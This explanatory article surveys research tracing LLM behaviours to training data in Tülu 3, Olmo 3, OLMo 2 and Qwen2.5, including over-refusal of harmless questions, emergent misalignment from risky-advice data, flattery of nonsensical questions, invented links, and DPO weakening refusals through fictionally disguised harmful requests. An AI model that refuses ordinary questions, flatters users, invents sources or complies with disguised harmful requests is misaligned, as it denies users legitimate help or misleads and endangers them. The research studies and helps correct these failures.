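TURF requires the training data. The researchers used it on Tülu 3, an open model from Ai2 with about 940,000 instruction examples. It works in four steps:

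1. A language model describes the bad response in short phrases and picks those most responsible for the failure.
2. TURF finds the 1,000 descriptions of training responses that are most similar to each chosen phrase.
3. It counts which features the matching training requests have in common.
4. It reports the most common of these features that the failing prompt also has.

Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions with unwanted code. In 831 of the 1,000 matches, the training request used highly formal language. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses came from one coding dataset.

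A similar association caused over-refusal in Tülu 3, which refused harmless questions about the iPhone 13. A keyword search found several training examples in which the assistant refused to give technical details of that phone. These were apparently meant to teach the model to protect confidential information, but it learned to refuse questions about the phone.

These matches are correlations, so Murray and colleagues tested some of them by retraining. Tülu 3 had learned from about 250 examples to correct users who credited an invention to the wrong person, but it also "corrected" users who credited the right person. Removing some of those examples or adding examples with true statements reduced the mistake, and the retrained models still rejected over 90% of the false statements. Adding examples may be the better fix because it keeps the behaviour that the original examples were meant to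 teach.

In another test, the researchers traced a stock closing phrase in Tülu 3's mathematics answers back to more than 100,000 training examples. When they removed the phrase from the instruction data, the retrained model never used it.

TURF covers only instruction data. DPO and reinforcement learning generally did not remove the accidental associations. They sometimes strengthened them and sometimes weakened them, and the researchers found no simple way to predict which. Most of the failures were mistakes or needless refusals, so the study offers less evidence about tracing dangerous answers.

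### When removing the examples changes nothing

Rosser and Lee (2026), writing on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, expected attribution to work on Olmo 3 as well. They and their colleagues chose seven behaviours that seemed to appear during SFT:

- using bold text and other formatting;
- presenting both sides of an issue;
- referring to ethical frameworks;
- leaning towards liberal political views;
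- leaning towards the Chinese government's views;
- telling users that their feelings are valid;
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else.

The researchers scored about 25,000 instruction examples with four methods: an influence-function method called EK-FAC, activation comparisons, a language-model judge, and a simple classifier trained on activations. For each behaviour and method, they removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of the examples, retrained the model and asked it 100 questions.

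Targeted removal of 10% of the data did better than random removal only for refusal and in one misleading case. Targeted removal of 25% seldom did much better than random removal. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained both the word "valid" and a word such as "feeling" or "concern". Removing 10% of the data, about 50 times as many examples, did not reduce how often the model told users that their feelings were valid.

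The classifier's ranking for ethical frameworks gave a misleading result. The model retrained using that ranking seemed to show less of the behaviour, but it scored like the model before SFT on every other behaviour too, so the training run had probably failed to produce a proper assistant.

Editing the examples did not work either. Rosser and Lee removed the bold markers from all the training data, but the retrained model used bold text as often as before.

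These failures could have come from faulty attribution methods, so the researchers also tested the methods on a deliberately contaminated dataset. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method | Risky examples removed | Ordinary examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
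|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random removal | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation comparison | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Classifier on activations | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0.00% |
| Removal by known source | 6,000 | 0 | 0.00% |

The control matters because random removal alone cut misalignment by about a quarter, even though it left the proportion of risky advice almost unchanged. EK-FAC did only slightly better.

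EK-FAC also removed more risky examples than the activation comparison but left twice as much misalignment. The activation comparison may have found the examples that contributed most to the misalignment, or the difference may come from chance variation between training runs. Either way, the number of bad examples a method removes does not reliably predict how much the misalignment will fall.

The judge did almost perfectly, but half of this dataset was bad advice on a single subject, which is easy to spot. The test shows that the methods weren't simply broken, but not that they could find a few scattered causes in a varied dataset.

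### Taught or brought out?

Rosser and Lee think that SFT mostly brought out behaviours the model already had. Before SFT, Olmo 3 goes through midtraining on data that includes instructions, worked reasoning and the Tülu 3 data, from which Ai2 adapted some of the later instruction data. The model may therefore have already learned several ways of acting as an assistant. Almost any instruction data could then make it act like an assistant more consistently, which would bring out habits that are part of that role, such as presenting both sides.

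Several results support this explanation. Most of the behaviours still appeared when the researchers trained the model only on coding problems or only on reasoning and science problems. Starting the midtrained model's reasoning with the word "Okay" was enough to make its answers more like those of the SFT model, and for some behaviours it removed the difference entirely.

Refusal, by contrast, did not increase at all after training on coding or reasoning alone, and starting with "Okay" had no effect on it. Adding the examples most associated with refusal to the coding data made the model begin to refuse. Removing examples also reduced refusal, so there is good evidence that SFT taught it.

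The explanation does not fit every result. Rosser and Lee concluded that SFT had also taught the model to validate feelings, but they could not remove that habit by filtering. When they repeated the test on a model that had not gone through midtraining, filtering worked somewhat better, which fits their explanation, but still less well than they had expected. They also consider whether the effect is spread so thinly across the dataset that no small group of examples is responsible. Subliminal learning shows that such effects can exist.

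The experiment was also small. To save money, the researchers used 1% of the original instruction data and trained with LoRA instead of changing all the weights. The resulting model gave usable, assistant-like answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published Olmo 3 model. Some of the measured changes may therefore reflect how well each training run taught the model to act as an assistant.

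*Watch the Weights* (2025) found a similar mismatch in an earlier OLMo model by looking for distinct directions in which fine-tuning had changed the weights. Political content made up 1.74% to 3.74% of the training data, yet none of the detected directions related to politics. Material about the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% of the data and accounted for three directions. The amount of data on a topic is therefore a poor guide to how much that data changes a model.

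### How the OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 results can both hold

The two studies covered different kinds of behaviour. In OLMo 2, the researchers traced a specific change that appeared during DPO, where thousands of preference pairs directly rewarded it. In Olmo 3, most of the behaviours were general habits that the model had probably learned before SFT. Removing an example from SFT cannot undo what a model learned from similar text at an earlier stage.

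The studies agree where they overlap, which is on refusal. Refusal was the only behaviour that Rosser and Lee could reliably filter, and the weakness in OLMo 2 was a loss of refusals. A model seems to learn whether to answer a particular kind of harmful request from examples that address such requests, and it does not learn this from coding problems.

The same contrast helps explain why removing a closing phrase from the training data worked for Tülu 3, while removing bold text failed for Olmo 3. Tülu 3 never produced the phrase when it was left out of the instruction data, so Murray and colleagues concluded that the phrase did not come from pre-training. Olmo 3 had very likely seen plenty of bold text during pre-training.

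Other differences may matter too. A wrongly labelled DPO pair pushes the model away from one answer and towards another, which a single SFT example cannot do. The OLMo 2 researchers also worked with the full preference dataset. These two studies don't show how much each difference contributed. A direct test would trace the same behaviour through the SFT and DPO stages of one model, using the same attribution methods.

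Before running data attribution, a developer can check whether the model already showed the behaviour before a given training stage. If it did, that stage's data cannot be the whole cause. The developer can also train the model on unrelated examples. If the behaviour still appears, removing a few suspicious examples probably won't help. Filtering the data is most promising when the behaviour is specific, first appears in that stage, and does not appear after training on unrelated examples.

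### Searching for a concept

Gradient methods usually start from one harmful response and look for training examples that would make it more likely. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, point out that the top-ranked examples often just share words with that response. When the test question mentioned taxes, for example, ordinary influence functions selected training text about taxes, even though the researchers were looking for the source of the model's malice.

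One method traces a concept, such as malice or flattery, instead of a single response. It represents the concept as a direction in the model's activations and estimates how much each training example pushes the model in that direction. For a question about violent revenge, the method identified training text about oppression and criminality.

Kowal and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets that can cause emergent misalignment. The method separated harmful from harmless examples better than ordinary influence functions did. Training on only the highest-scoring 10 to 20% of a dataset could also make a model more malicious than training on all of it. For insecure code, measured malice rose from about 1% to about 10%. This is useful evidence of causation because it shows that the selected examples have a stronger effect than average.

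The researchers also showed that two simpler activation methods approximate theirs and run more than 20 times faster. One of these methods selected the safest 5% of examples from OpenAssistant, a collection of real instruction data. A model trained on only those examples followed instructions as well as one trained on the whole collection and was substantially less malicious. The fast methods work well when the training data resembles the situations in which the behaviour appears, but the slower gradient methods are more reliable when the two are very different.

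### Predicting what preference data will teach

Some activation methods need only the model as it was before training, so developers could use them to look for problems in advance. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) developed this idea at Goodfire in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, and the company calls it predictive data debugging.

They started with an SFT version of Llama-3.1-8B and used a sparse autoencoder to separate its activations into features. For each pair in Dolci, the preference data behind Olmo 3, they recorded which features were stronger in the preferred answer and which in the rejected one. They then grouped related features and looked for groups that the labels consistently favoured. They also ran DPO and compared the model's answers before and after.

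Predictions about general changes had an R² of 0.9, accounting for 90% of the variation in how much the groups of features changed. R² was 0.58 for changes tied to particular kinds of prompt. Many of those kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1% of the data, so their effects were small and hard to measure. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so predictions might be less accurate for the unusual prompts that red teams write.

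Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary that also advertises the company's software, describes an analysis that predicted training on the Dolci preference data would weaken a model's safeguards. In standard tests, the model did comply with more harmful requests after DPO. The summary traces part of this change to pairs in which a fictional setting disguised a harmful request and the preferred answer complied. The model also refused fewer harmless requests, so DPO seems to have made it more willing to answer in general.

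Bhalla and colleagues tried several repairs on four models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The most consistent was to change the reward during training:

new reward = original reward − λ × score for the unwanted concept

The number λ sets the strength of the correction. Filtering can only stop the data from teaching a behaviour, but a large enough λ can push the model towards the opposite behaviour. With this correction, the models refused more harmful requests and kept much of the general improvement from DPO.

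The method also found problems that few people would think to test for. One group of preference pairs rewarded stories in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. Some other pairs rewarded flattering replies to nonsensical physics questions, and others rewarded lists of links on sensitive topics. Almost all the links that the trained model produced were invented.

These narrow behaviours were harder to repair. For four of them, the best correction reduced the behaviour on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for the invented links. For another of the four, writing fan fiction on questionable themes, DPO still made the behaviour somewhat stronger after the researchers removed the matching preference pairs. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data. Rosser and Lee ran into the same difficulty, which here involved preference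 data. An earlier stage had already taught the behaviour, and later training could strengthen it even without the most obvious examples.

### Why the data had to be open

All the work on OLMo and Tülu relied on material that most developers keep private. Ai2 (2026) lists what Goodfire needed for its analysis of Dolci: the individual preferred and rejected answers, the versions of the model between training stages, the training recipes, and a standard set of tests. Xiao and Aranguri needed the intermediate versions to find that OLMo 2's weakness appeared during DPO, and the recipe to repeat that stage while changing only the data.

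Murray and colleagues found failures in Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, but could trace failures to training data only in Tülu 3. For the commercial models, they could identify prompt features associated with a failure, but could only guess which data had produced the association. The developers of those models have the necessary data and could run the same analysis.

Publishing the data from only one training stage would not be enough. Someone who had only Olmo 3's instruction data could have removed every example with bold text, seen no change and concluded that attribution does not work. Rosser and Lee could suggest a better explanation because Ai2 had also published the midtraining data, which contained many similar examples.
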